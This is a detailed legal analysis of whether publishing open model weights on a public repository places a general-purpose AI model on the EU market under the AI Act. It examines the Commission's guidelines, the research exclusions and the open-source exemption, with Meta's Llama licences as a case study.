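# Does uploading open weights to a public repository place a model on the EU market under the AI Act?

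## What the AI Act says and what depends on the answer

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and one of its chapters covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and image generators. The duties in that chapter fall on whoever places such a model on the EU market. Suppose a company in Singapore trains a language model and uploads it to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The company has no office in the EU and sells nothing there, but an engineer in Lyon can download the model and build a product on it. The company has duties under that chapter only if the upload placed the model on the EU market. Those duties would include paperwork for the EU authorities and possibly much more.

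The company mainly uploads a set of weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that determine what it produces from a given input. Weights are open when the developer publishes them for anyone to download and run, under whatever licence. A repository is a public site, such as Hugging Face or GitHub, that hosts files for download. When a company instead runs a chatbot or an application programming interface (API), the model stays on the company's own servers and each European customer has an account, often with an address and a bill. A company that uploads weights to a repository may see little more than a download count, and it cannot take back the copies people have downloaded.

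### The conditions that bring an uploader under the Act

The route from upload to duties runs through four definitions in Article 3 and a rule on scope in Article 2.

The model must be general-purpose. Under Article 3(63), that means it has "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream products. Nobody can measure generality directly, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) presume that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images from text or video from text. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, and 10^23 FLOP is about what it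 takes to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset.

*Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, treats this indicator as a presumption that evidence can rebut in either direction. A model that only transcribes speech stays outside the definition even at 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold can fall within it. The Commission proposed 10^22 in its April 2025 consultation, then raised the figure to 10^23, explaining that the smaller models among its reference examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it thought unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The threshold therefore excludes much research work before the question of whether an upload was commercial arises. This condition causes little difficulty for the Singapore company because it depends on what the model can do, and the definition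 applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market".

The company must also be a provider. Under Article 3(3), a provider is a person or body that develops a model, or gets someone else to develop it, and uses its own name or brand when placing the model on the market. It does not matter whether users pay. The Singapore company trained the model and published it under its own name, so it easily meets every part of the definition except possibly placing the model on the market. A developer that has not placed its model on the EU market is not a provider under the Act, and the duties do not apply to it.

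The answer depends on two definitions. Under Article 3(9), placing on the market means first making a model available on the EU market. Under Article 3(10), making available means supplying the model "for distribution or use on the Union market" and "in the course of a commercial activity". The definition expressly includes supply free of charge, so offering a free download can still count.

Two elements of Article 3(10) are in dispute for uploads. The first is whether a file that anyone in the world can download is supplied on the Union market if the uploader targeted no particular audience. The second is whether a free upload is part of a commercial activity. A commercial activity is easier to argue for a company that sells access to the same model elsewhere than for a university group or a hobbyist. The other conditions seldom raise problems specific to uploads.

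The company's location does not exempt it either, because Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market wherever they are established. For AI systems, meaning finished applications as opposed to the models inside them, Article 2(1)(c) also covers foreign providers whose systems produce output that people use in the EU. The Act has no equivalent rule for models. Its importer and distributor roles, which in other product law give the authorities someone closer to home to pursue, also cover only AI systems. Whether the Act applies to a foreign developer of a model therefore depends on whether the developer places that model on the EU market.

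The strongest textual support for treating an upload as placing a model on the market is recital 97, which lists direct download as one way of doing so, alongside software libraries, APIs and physical copies. Recitals form the preamble of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties. Recital 97 also states only a possibility, that models "may be placed on the market" by download. It rules out the argument that a download is the wrong kind of supply, but leaves open when a download page supplies the EU market in particular. The Commission's guidelines go further and list a first upload to a public repository for download on the EU market as an example of placing on the market.

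Some exclusions in Article 2 are narrower than they first appear. Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source releases from much of the Act, but it applies to AI systems, which recital 97 distinguishes from models. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which does not describe a general chat model published for anyone to use. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so whether it applies depends on when that happens.

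### Duties, dates and fines

If the company has placed its model on the EU market, it takes on the duties in the table below. The table follows the European Commission's *General FAQ*, with article numbers added. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models.

| Duty | Article | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | 53(1)(a) | Record the model's architecture, training, testing, compute and energy use, keep the record current, and give it to the AI Office on request |
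| Information for downstream developers | 53(1)(b) | Tell firms that build the model into their own systems what it can do, where it fails and how to integrate it |
| Copyright policy | 53(1)(c) | Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rightsholders who have reserved their rights |
| Training-data summary | 53(1)(d) | Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used in training |
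| Authorised representative | 54 | If established outside the EU, appoint a person or firm in the EU before placing the model on the market |
| Extra duties for models with systemic risk | 52 and 55 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its infrastructure |

The last row concerns the most advanced models, which the Act classifies as having systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this category once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the indicator for a general-purpose model. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. A provider may argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, but the duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument. For models without systemic risk, an open-source exemption can remove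 the two documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative, but the provider still needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary.

Some of this work comes before the upload. A foreign provider must already have its representative in place, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass 10^25 FLOP. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts, so the notification can be due while the model is still in training. A company planning a public release on that scale therefore needs legal advice before it knows whether Europeans will download the files.

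The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not require them to retrain such a model for past actions where that is impossible, but they must disclose and justify the gap.

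Because of this last deadline, a company can be better off if its upload counts as placing the model on the EU market. Suppose the Singapore company uploaded its weights in June 2025 and opened an API to European customers in October 2025. If the upload counts, the model reached the EU market before the cut-off and the company has until August 2027 to comply. If the upload does not count, the API was the first supply and the duties have applied since October 2025. Later changes to the model need not change the deadline, because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, before and after release.

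The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and request measures up to and including recalling the model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. Above EUR 500 million in turnover, the 3% is higher, so a company with EUR 10 billion in turnover could be fined up to EUR 300 million. Below that, the maximum is EUR 15 million, which is three quarters of a year's turnover for a start-up with EUR 20 million. These are maximums, and the Commission has to weigh the circumstances of each case. Because the percentage applies to worldwide turnover, having no revenue in Europe does not lower the maximum.

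### Which text applies, and who interprets it

The EU amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026 through the "Digital Omnibus on AI", the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July. The amendments left all the provisions relevant here unchanged: the scope rule in Article 2(1)(a), the four definitions, the duties in Articles 51 to 55, the fines in Article 101 and the dates for general-purpose models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the same wording for the scope rule and for the definitions of provider, placing on the market and making available. The widely reported postponements, to December 2027 and August 2028, concern high-risk AI systems.

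The Omnibus changed a few related provisions. It removed the Commission's power to give general validity, by a formal act, to codes of practice, which providers can sign voluntarily to help demonstrate compliance. It also changed the list of subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines. Finally, it capped fines for small mid-cap companies at the lower of the percentage and the fixed sum, but only for fines under Article 99. Article 101 governs fines on model providers, so the cap does not apply to a mid-sized developer of open weights.

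The guidelines also appear to be unchanged, though the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to 28 April 2026 in one passage and 18 July 2026 in another. The Commission's text is dated 18 July 2025, exactly a year before the second date, and Mayer Brown describes the same 10^23 threshold. The European Commission's accompanying web page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, mentioned no revision as of April 2026. The most likely explanation is that the firm misdated the 2025 document. The Commission has reserved the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines, so a developer relying on a particular example should check the current version.

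The European Commission acknowledges that even the current version of the guidelines does not bind providers, and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. It adds that each case needs its own assessment. The Singapore company is therefore free to read "on the Union market" more narrowly than the Commission does. But the Commission alone enforces these duties, and it has announced that it will do so according to its own reading, so Bird & Bird call the guidelines a de facto standard for compliance. A company that disagrees can ignore the guidelines and challenge any decision the Commission takes against it in the EU courts.

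## Whether a public upload is enough: the Commission's reading and the arguments against it

The European Commission considers an ordinary upload enough. Section 3.1.2 of its guidelines gives nine examples of placing a general-purpose model on the market. One is a first upload to a public catalogue, hub or repository "for direct download on the Union market". Others include offering access through an API, building the model into a phone app, and running it only inside a company, if the internal process is essential to a service the company provides to others.

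Under section 3.1.1, the Commission treats a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository as the provider, so the developer has the provider's duties. Hugging Face therefore does not become the provider of the three million models on its site. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, suggest that hosts might still face legal exposure when their users fail to comply. That is hard to reconcile with section 3.1.1, at least for the duties on model providers, and the Act's distributor role covers only AI systems. But Hugging Face also hosts over a million demo applications, some of which may be AI systems with their own rules.

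The words "on the Union market" could mean that the uploader must aim the download at Europe, or only that Europeans can download the file. The AI Office's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, had a shorter example, a model "uploaded to a public repository for direct download". The final version adds "for the first time" and "on the Union market", but the Commission added the same phrases to almost every other example, including the API and the phone app. The drafters were most likely matching the examples to the definition in Article 3(9), which contains both elements. Nothing suggests that they meant to narrow the repository example in particular.

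Section 3.1.3 of the guidelines supports the broader reading. It concerns a developer that supplies a model to a company outside the EU, which then builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU. The Commission treats the original developer as the provider unless it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", so a developer that says nothing about Europe is covered. It would be odd if a developer that also said nothing, but let Europeans download its weights directly, were not covered. The phrase "on the Union market" probably requires only that people in the EU can get the file. A normal Hugging Face page meets that condition, though a repository that blocks European visitors would not.

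### Free uploads and commercial activity

Article 3(10) covers free supply, but only in the course of a commercial activity, which the Act does not define. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2026) summarises the definition in the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules. Commercial activity there means providing goods in a business-related context. Whether a supply qualifies depends on how regularly the supplier provides such goods, what the product is, who the supplier is and what it intends. A non-profit can meet this test, but a charity or hobbyist that supplies something occasionally does not.

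Suppose the Singapore company releases open weights to attract developers to its paid cloud service, and regularly publishes models under the same brand it uses for sales. The release is a commercial activity on almost any reading, even if the company calls it a gift to the research community.

The Blue Guide's exception fits a hobbyist who trains a model at home and shares it, though the question seldom arises for models trained from scratch because of the cost. The AI Office estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. A chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second that achieves 40% of it needs about 70,000 hours to reach 10^23 FLOP. Renting the chip for that long at $2 an hour would cost about $140,000.

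A university lab is harder to classify. A single model published alongside a paper looks like occasional supply outside a business context. A business context is much easier to find if the lab releases a new version every few months, has industrial sponsors and owns part of a spin-off that sells support.

Wernick and Meding think that even ordinary academic publishing may count, though they accept that the term "commercial" is ambiguous. To them, the term seems to cover professional activity in general, because the Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities and "other bodies" and the Act exempts non-professional use. Neither point is strong. The definition of a provider also covers those who put AI systems into service, which requires no commercial activity, so it had to include public bodies anyway. The exemption for non-professional use is in Article 3(4), which is about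 people who use AI systems. For supply, the legislators chose the word "commercial", and much professional work is not commercial.

Under Recital 103, making AI components available through open repositories is not in itself monetisation. Monetisation affects whether a provider keeps the open-source exemption, so the recital does not settle whether an upload places a model on the market. The AI Office used the recital only to address the exemption in its draft, and in the final guidelines the Commission discusses monetisation in section 4.2.2, among the conditions for the exemption.

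A release can be commercial without being monetised. The Commission does not count optional paid services offered alongside a free model as monetisation, so the Singapore company could promote its cloud service and still pass that part of the exemption test. The exemption relieves certain providers of some duties, and only someone who has supplied a model in the course of a commercial activity is its provider. If unmonetised releases could never be commercial, the exemption would apply to nobody. Some free uploads can therefore be commercial, though this does not prove that all are.

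### Research labs and the research exclusions

Wernick and Meding mainly warn researchers, arguing that publishing code and models can end the Act's exemption for research. Large machine-learning conferences encourage authors to publish both with their papers, usually on GitHub or Hugging Face, and many authors assume that the Act does not apply to research.

Article 2(6) exempts only models developed and "put into service" solely for scientific research. Wernick and Meding read this as covering in-house research and direct use by a research partner, but not publication, because publishing a model places it on the market rather than putting it into service. They also doubt that uploading is part of research, since a researcher can finish the investigation without it.

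This reading has a difficulty. The Act defines "putting into service" only for AI systems. If that definition applied strictly, Article 2(6) could never cover a model, even though it names models. A court would therefore have reason to read the phrase more loosely, perhaps as "used". Even then, the lab would have to show that research was the model's sole purpose, which is hard for weights that anyone may download and build into a product.

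Article 2(8) offers less support because it covers only work done before a model reaches the market. If uploading places the model on the market, the exclusion ends at the upload. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) contains a similar exception with the same limit.

To lower the risk, Wernick and Meding advise researchers to publish models without applications around them, state that the release is only for scientific research, and restrict access and use accordingly. They admit that this advice does not work well for general-purpose models, but they do not discuss how it affects the open-source exemption. In section 4.2.1 of its guidelines, the European Commission lists a research-only restriction among the terms that disqualify a licence from that exemption. A lab that follows the advice strengthens its claim to the research exclusion in Article 2(6), but if that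 claim fails, the lab must provide the technical documentation that an open licence would have exempted it from providing.

A university's better argument is that its upload was not a commercial activity. Recital 109 supports this because it excludes people who develop models for "non-professional or scientific research purposes" from the need to comply, and only encourages them to do so voluntarily. A recital cannot create an exemption, but it can help a court decide how broadly to read "commercial". The argument also gets support from the Commission's decision to raise its compute threshold because research models from non-commercial groups were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. A corporate research lab would have a much harder time making this argument, even if its work looks the same as a university's.

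Wernick and Meding note that the Act's fines mainly target companies but can also apply to public bodies such as universities. Interoperable Europe, a Commission website, reported in January 2026 that stakeholders were asking for more detailed guidance on the research exemptions.

### Whether a worldwide download targets Europe

The other main objection is that a file offered to the whole world is not offered to the EU in particular. Under Article 6 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general regulation on market surveillance, products offered for sale online count as made available on the market if the offer targets end users in the Union. The European Commission's 2022 Blue Guide says an offer does this when the seller "directs, by any means, its activities to a Member State". The Guide also refers to websites with "an ordering and shipping system".

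Deli-Vidács (2024) is more specific in *The Blue Guide*, a presentation from the Commission department responsible for the guide of the same name. A website does not target the EU merely because people there can open it. The signs of targeting are delivering to the EU, accepting payment from EU users and using EU languages. The Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), a judgment on consumer contracts, when it held that a website's accessibility alone did not show that a trader was directing its activities to a country.

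These signs fit a model download badly:

| Sign of targeting | What a typical repository page shows |
|---|---|
| Delivery to the EU | Anyone can download the file, and the uploader does not choose destinations |
| Payment by EU users | There is no price, so there is no currency or payment method to examine |
| EU languages | The page is usually in English, an official EU language that developers use everywhere |

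Other evidence may be more informative about a particular uploader. A company might advertise the model's performance in German and Polish, or sell API access to the same model in euros. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote a Hugging Face page that requires users in the EU to acknowledge that EU rules, including the AI Act, apply to their use of the model. The uploader probably wanted to shift responsibility to those users, but the requirement also shows that the uploader expected users in the EU.

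The targeting test in Article 6 of Regulation 2019/1020 does not apply directly to models. Article 74 of the AI Act extends that Regulation to AI systems, but for providers of general-purpose models, Article 94 applies only the procedural rights in Article 18 of the Regulation. The Commission's guidance provides a weaker basis for applying the test to models. At the end of section 3.1.2, the Commission asks readers to interpret its examples in line with the Blue Guide, which explains the test, and to assess each case separately. An uploader can therefore use the guidance to argue that its download page did not target the EU.

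The Commission can reasonably reply that the targeting test, which decides when an offer counts, matters most before anyone has bought anything. Once a product arrives, there is less need to examine the offer. The law firm Cooley (2022) quotes the Blue Guide as treating physical delivery to end users in the EU as "irrefutable confirmation" that a product is on the EU market. By analogy, the download by the engineer in Lyon completes the supply, whether or not the repository page targeted the EU.

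The analogy is imperfect because a seller who posts a parcel to Lyon has read the address and chosen to send it there. An uploader could compare the engineer to a tourist who buys a gadget in Singapore and carries it home for personal use, which the Blue Guide does not treat as placing on the market. That comparison suits someone experimenting at home better than a company that downloads the weights to build a product. If the uploader's duties began with the first European download, it would also rarely know the date. The Commission avoids this problem by using the upload date.

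Even if the targeting objection succeeds, it may not help an uploader much. Under section 3.1.3 of the guidelines, once another company builds the model into a system and places that system on the EU market, the Commission considers the model placed there too. It treats the original developer as the model's provider unless the developer has clearly excluded the EU. For a popular model, this could happen within days of the upload. The objection is therefore most useful to the developer of a model that few Europeans use, whom the Commission has little reason to pursue.

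### What open-source groups asked for and what they got

In July 2023, while the EU institutions were negotiating the Act, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, the research group EleutherAI, the dataset publisher LAION and the think tank Open Future published a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They argued that open-source developers work by sharing unfinished and reusable components in public, and that rules written for companies selling finished products would discourage this. They asked lawmakers to make clear that developing open-source components together and putting them in public repositories does not bring a developer under the Act. They also wanted a research exception allowing limited real-world testing, and proportionate requirements for foundation models, then the term for large general-purpose models.

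The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 had already included a recital under which making free and open-source AI components available on open repositories would not constitute placing them on the market. Even that text excluded foundation models from its exemption for open-source components. The final Act replaced the statement about placing on the market with a narrower one, in recital 103, that making components available through open repositories is not in itself monetisation. The organisations got an exemption from some duties, but not the general protection for sharing that they had asked for. A court could reasonably infer that the legislators considered a rule protecting uploads and decided against it.

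They did adopt something close to it a few months later in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on the security of software and connected devices. That act also applies to products made available on the market in the course of a commercial activity. According to its recitals, merely hosting a product on an open repository does not make it available on the market, which mainly protects sites such as GitHub. The recitals also exclude from commercial activity the supply of open-source software that the manufacturer does not monetise, which protects the developers who upload to those sites.

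The best legal argument for a company that gives its model away and earns nothing from it would be that the same words should have the same meaning in both laws. But this conflicts with the structure of the AI Act, whose open-source exemption makes sense only if some unmonetised releases are commercial. The other law's recitals also cannot supply what the legislators left out of the AI Act.

In a later guide for open-source developers, first published in December 2024, Hugging Face accepts that open releases can fall under the Act and explains the duties that remain for those who release general-purpose models openly. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found a notice on Hugging Face in which the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators, withdrew support for both, partly in anticipation of the Act's requirements.

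Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million repository pages in September 2026 and found that only 1,394, or 0.033%, referred to the Act in a relevant way. Many of the others describe datasets or small models with no duties under this chapter, and companies may handle compliance elsewhere, so the figure does not measure how many break the rules. Only nine pages claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. None of the examples the researchers quote relies on targeting or commercial activity. One owner relied on the 10^23 FLOP threshold and attributed it to the Act, although it comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

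## Meta's Llama, EU exclusions and the open-source exemption

A developer can try to avoid the EU duties by keeping its model out of the EU. Meta did this with some versions of Llama, the family of language models whose weights it has published since 2023. It refuses to license people and companies based in the EU to use the versions that accept images, though most of the world can use them for free. Whether this keeps the models off the EU market depends on how complete the refusal is.

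### Excluding the EU by licence

Suppose the Singapore company supplies its model only to a firm in Zurich, which builds it into a translation app and sells the app in France. Under section 3.1.3 of its guidelines, the European Commission treats the Singapore company as the model's provider and the Zurich firm as responsible for the app.

If the Singapore company has clearly excluded the EU, and the exclusion covers building the model into systems intended for the EU, the Zurich firm becomes the model's provider. It then takes on the duties for the model as well as those for its app.

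That could leave the Zurich firm with duties it cannot perform, such as summarising training data it has never seen. The legal basis is also weak, because the firm neither developed the model nor had it developed, so it does not fit the Act's definition of a provider. The Commission says it wants every general-purpose model used in the EU to comply with the Act, but a court might conclude that a model whose developer has excluded the EU has no provider. In practice the rule mainly gives firms a reason to avoid such models.

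The Commission wrote this rule for models first supplied outside the EU and does not explain what happens when a developer forbids EU use but uploads the weights to a repository that Europeans can reach. The developer's best argument comes from Article 3(10), which requires supply "for distribution or use on the Union market". A developer that forbids all use there can plausibly deny supplying the model for that purpose. The argument is stronger if the developer also blocks European downloads, and weaker if it knows that Europeans ignore the licence and does nothing.

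### Whom Meta excludes

Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, includes text-only models and multimodal ones, which accept images as well as text. Meta's *Use Policy* for that version withholds the licence rights in the multimodal models from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* contains the same clause, which covers every Llama 4 model released in April 2025 because they all accept images. Meta also enforced the Llama 3.2 restriction with a technical block. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* quotes a notice on the Hugging Face pages that Meta had "disallowed access to this model in the EU".

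Both policies exempt end users of products that contain the models. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based outside the EU may sell products containing the multimodal models in the EU. Developers in its EU offices may also work with the models, but a separate affiliate based in the EU may not. An engineer in Lyon employed by an American company can therefore use Llama 4 at work but not for a personal project.

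This falls well short of the standard in section 3.1.3, because Meta's restriction depends on where the licensee is based, while the Commission's test concerns where people distribute and use the model. The Zurich firm could build its app on Llama 4 and sell it in France with Meta's permission. On the Commission's reading, Meta would then be the provider of Llama 4.

Meta could reply that it never supplied the weights to anyone in the EU and that the app's French customers receive only the model's answers. But Article 3(10) covers supply for use as well as for distribution, and under recital 97 the rules for models continue to apply when a model forms part of a system. Meta would also struggle to call this use unforeseen, because it has told companies that they may sell such products in Europe.

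Meta does not exclude the EU from using the text-only models. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) grants worldwide rights and makes Meta Platforms Ireland Limited the licensor for anyone in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. These terms are unusually clear evidence that Meta expects European users, so it would be very difficult for Meta to argue that offering these models for worldwide download does not target Europe.

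The Chinese technology company Tencent included a much wider exclusion in its 2024 licence for HunyuanVideo, a video-generation model. The licence forbids any use of the model or its output in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, so a firm that sold a product containing the model in France would breach it. The exclusion probably meets the Commission's standard, at least for a model that reaches the EU inside another company's product. Tencent appears to have taken a different approach with a later model, Hy3. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an online tracker of the training-data summaries that the Act requires, lists a summary that Tencent published for Hy3.

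### What the open-source exemption requires

Once Meta has placed a Llama model without systemic risk on the EU market, the model's licence determines whether the open-source exemption exempts Meta from the documentation duties and the duty to appoint an authorised representative. Meta must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, whatever the licence. The European Commission explains that publishing weights does not necessarily reveal what data the model was trained on or whether the developer respected copyright.

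In section 4.2 of the guidelines, the Commission sets conditions for the open-source exemption on the licence, payment and published information. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and a provider that withholds any of these rights loses the exemption. Identity checks for security are acceptable if they do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. The provider may require attribution and may require others to share the model on comparable terms. It may not limit the model to non-commercial use, or require separate commercial licences for particular uses or an additional licence for large companies.

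The main exception is that a developer may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria.

The payment condition covers more than a purchase price. A developer monetises its model if academics can use it free but businesses must pay, or if the model is available only through the developer's own website and that site carries paid advertising. Requiring users to provide personal data also counts, unless the developer needs the data strictly for security and gains nothing commercially from it.

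Finally, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The usage information includes the kinds of input and output the model handles, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a system.

### Llama's licence, clause by clause

The table compares Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 with the Commission's conditions.

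| Meta's term | Commission's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Free, worldwide right to use, copy, modify and distribute | Required | Meets the condition |
| Distributors must include the licence and a notice, and display "Built with Llama" | Attribution is acceptable | Probably meets it |
| The name of any distributed model trained with Llama or its outputs must begin with "Llama" | Restrictions should go no further than attribution and comparable terms | Doubtful |
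| Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate licence | User-scale thresholds disqualify a licence | Fails |
| No use in operating critical infrastructure, among other prohibited uses | Proportionate safety restrictions are acceptable | Arguable |
| No rights in the multimodal models for people and companies based in the EU | Anyone interested must be able to obtain the model | Fails for those models |
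| The licence ends if the user sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes its intellectual property | No specific rule | Uncertain |

On the Commission's reading, the 700-million-user clause is enough to disqualify Llama from the exemption. The Commission gives almost exactly this clause as an example of a disqualifying restriction and makes no allowance for high thresholds. A company above the threshold must ask Meta for a licence, which Meta can refuse. Very few companies are affected, and Meta counts the users of a company and its affiliates in the month before the model's release, so a start-up that passes the threshold later can keep using that version. Meta could argue that a term affecting a handful of rivals leaves the model open to practically everyone, and Article 53(2) does not mention user numbers.

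The naming rule requires a developer who uses Llama to write training examples for an unrelated model to put "Llama" at the start of that model's name, even though the new model contains none of Llama's weights. This goes further than crediting the creator of something one redistributes, but a court might still treat it as an unusual form of attribution. The rule is therefore a weaker ground for refusing the exemption than the user threshold.

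The ban on operating critical infrastructure has a clearer safety purpose. Meta's FAQ gives the example of an electricity company that wants help managing a city's grid. The company may not use Llama for this, even with official certification, but it may use the model for work unrelated to running the grid. Mistakes in running a grid can endanger people, which supports Meta's case for the ban. But the ban also covers low-risk uses with good safeguards, which the Commission could consider disproportionate.

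### Whether Llama is open source

Meta has long called Llama open source. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in a July 2024 essay that open models let developers adapt them to their needs, keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on a single supplier. Llama's licence gives most developers those benefits. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI. Meta replied that no single definition existed and that earlier ones did not capture the complexity of current models.

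In *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative rejects Meta's use of the term "open source". The organisation's software definition forbids discrimination against persons, groups or fields of activity. Llama's user threshold treats some companies differently, and its use policy prohibits use in entire fields. A contributor to the discussion of the statement later added that Llama 4 also excluded Europeans.

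The Commission is more lenient than the Open Source Initiative about safety restrictions, so a licence that forbade only a few dangerous uses could qualify for the exemption without meeting the Initiative's definition. The Commission also does not require information about training data for the exemption, while the 2024 definition of open-source AI does. Meta could therefore keep a narrow set of safety restrictions and qualify for the exemption, but it would have to drop the user threshold and the EU exclusion.

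In its FAQ, Meta answers the question of whether Llama is open source more cautiously than Zuckerberg does. It says the models come under a "bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protection against misuse. That description is fair, but it would not help Meta claim the open-source exemption.

### Which Llama models the exemption could cover

Even a fully open licence would leave Meta with all the duties for its largest Llama model, because the model's training compute exceeds the threshold for presumed systemic risk. Meta's 2024 technical paper on Llama 3 gives the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. The Commission's rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (the word fragments a model learns from) and then by six. With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, it gives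 about the same figure.

Meta released the model in July 2024, so it has until 2 August 2027 to comply. It might also contest the classification. The European Commission decides whether a model is among the "most advanced" by comparing it with the others that exist when the provider notifies the Commission, not with a fixed level of capability. A model from 2024 is far behind the best models of 2026. If the Commission accepted that argument, Meta could claim the open-source exemption, but the 700-million-user clause, which also appears in the Llama 3.1 licence, would still be an obstacle.

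Llama 4 is probably below the threshold. Its two released models, Scout and Maverick, each use 17 billion parameters for any given token, and Meta reports training Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion. The same rule gives roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP for Scout and 2 × 10^24 for Maverick. These estimates are rough because the Commission offers the formula for models that use all their parameters at once. Meta also trained both models partly on the outputs of a larger one, but the Commission does not count the compute used to train that larger model. The licence therefore probably determines whether Meta owes the documentation for Llama 4.

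The deadline for Llama 4 depends on when the first product containing it reached the EU. If that happened before 2 August 2025, Meta has until August 2027. AIAL lists no training-data summary for any Llama model, but it does not include Llama among the 46 models whose summaries it considers missing. This omission is consistent with the later deadline for older models.

### From withholding models to releasing them

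Meta announced in July 2024 that it would not offer its upcoming multimodal models in the EU, and blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Its main concern at the time was whether data-protection law would let it train on Europeans' posts, so the decision is weak evidence that open-weight developers were leaving Europe because of the AI Act. Meta later included EU exclusions in its Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 policies.

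The AI Act was directly at issue a year later, when Meta refused to sign the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, as PPC Land reported in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Providers that do not sign still have the same duties under the Act. The European Commission expects them to show how they comply by other means, for example by comparing their measures with the code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

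Meta then released its next major model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives 8 April 2026 as the date Meta placed Muse Spark on the EU market and names the company's Irish subsidiary as the provider. An EU provider does not need an authorised representative, so Meta does not need the open-source exemption from that requirement if the subsidiary also provides its open models. According to the summary, the training data includes public Facebook and Instagram posts, and the provider has not signed the code.

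In July 2026, Meta removed both the EU ban on multimodal access and the 700-million-user limit from the terms of its API, according to ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026), an automated record of changes to companies' terms. Those terms govern access to models on Meta's servers and do not change the licences for Llama weights that people have already downloaded.

In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a laptop. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no user threshold or regional exclusion, so a company in Lyon can use, modify and resell the model on the same terms as one in California. This makes Muse Glimmer a much better candidate for the open-source exemption than any Llama model. It would also have needed about 55 trillion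 training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, a very large number for a model of its size. Meta has published a training-data summary, which the Act requires even of exempt providers, but AIAL graded it C for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

On the same day, Zuckerberg published a long essay in favour of American open-source AI. Fortune (2026) reported that he presented open models as a way to compete with Chinese developers and to stop a few companies from controlling powerful AI. Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. When it released the more capable Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it had not decided whether to publish its weights too. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the open-source exemption would not help with a model advanced enough to have systemic risk.

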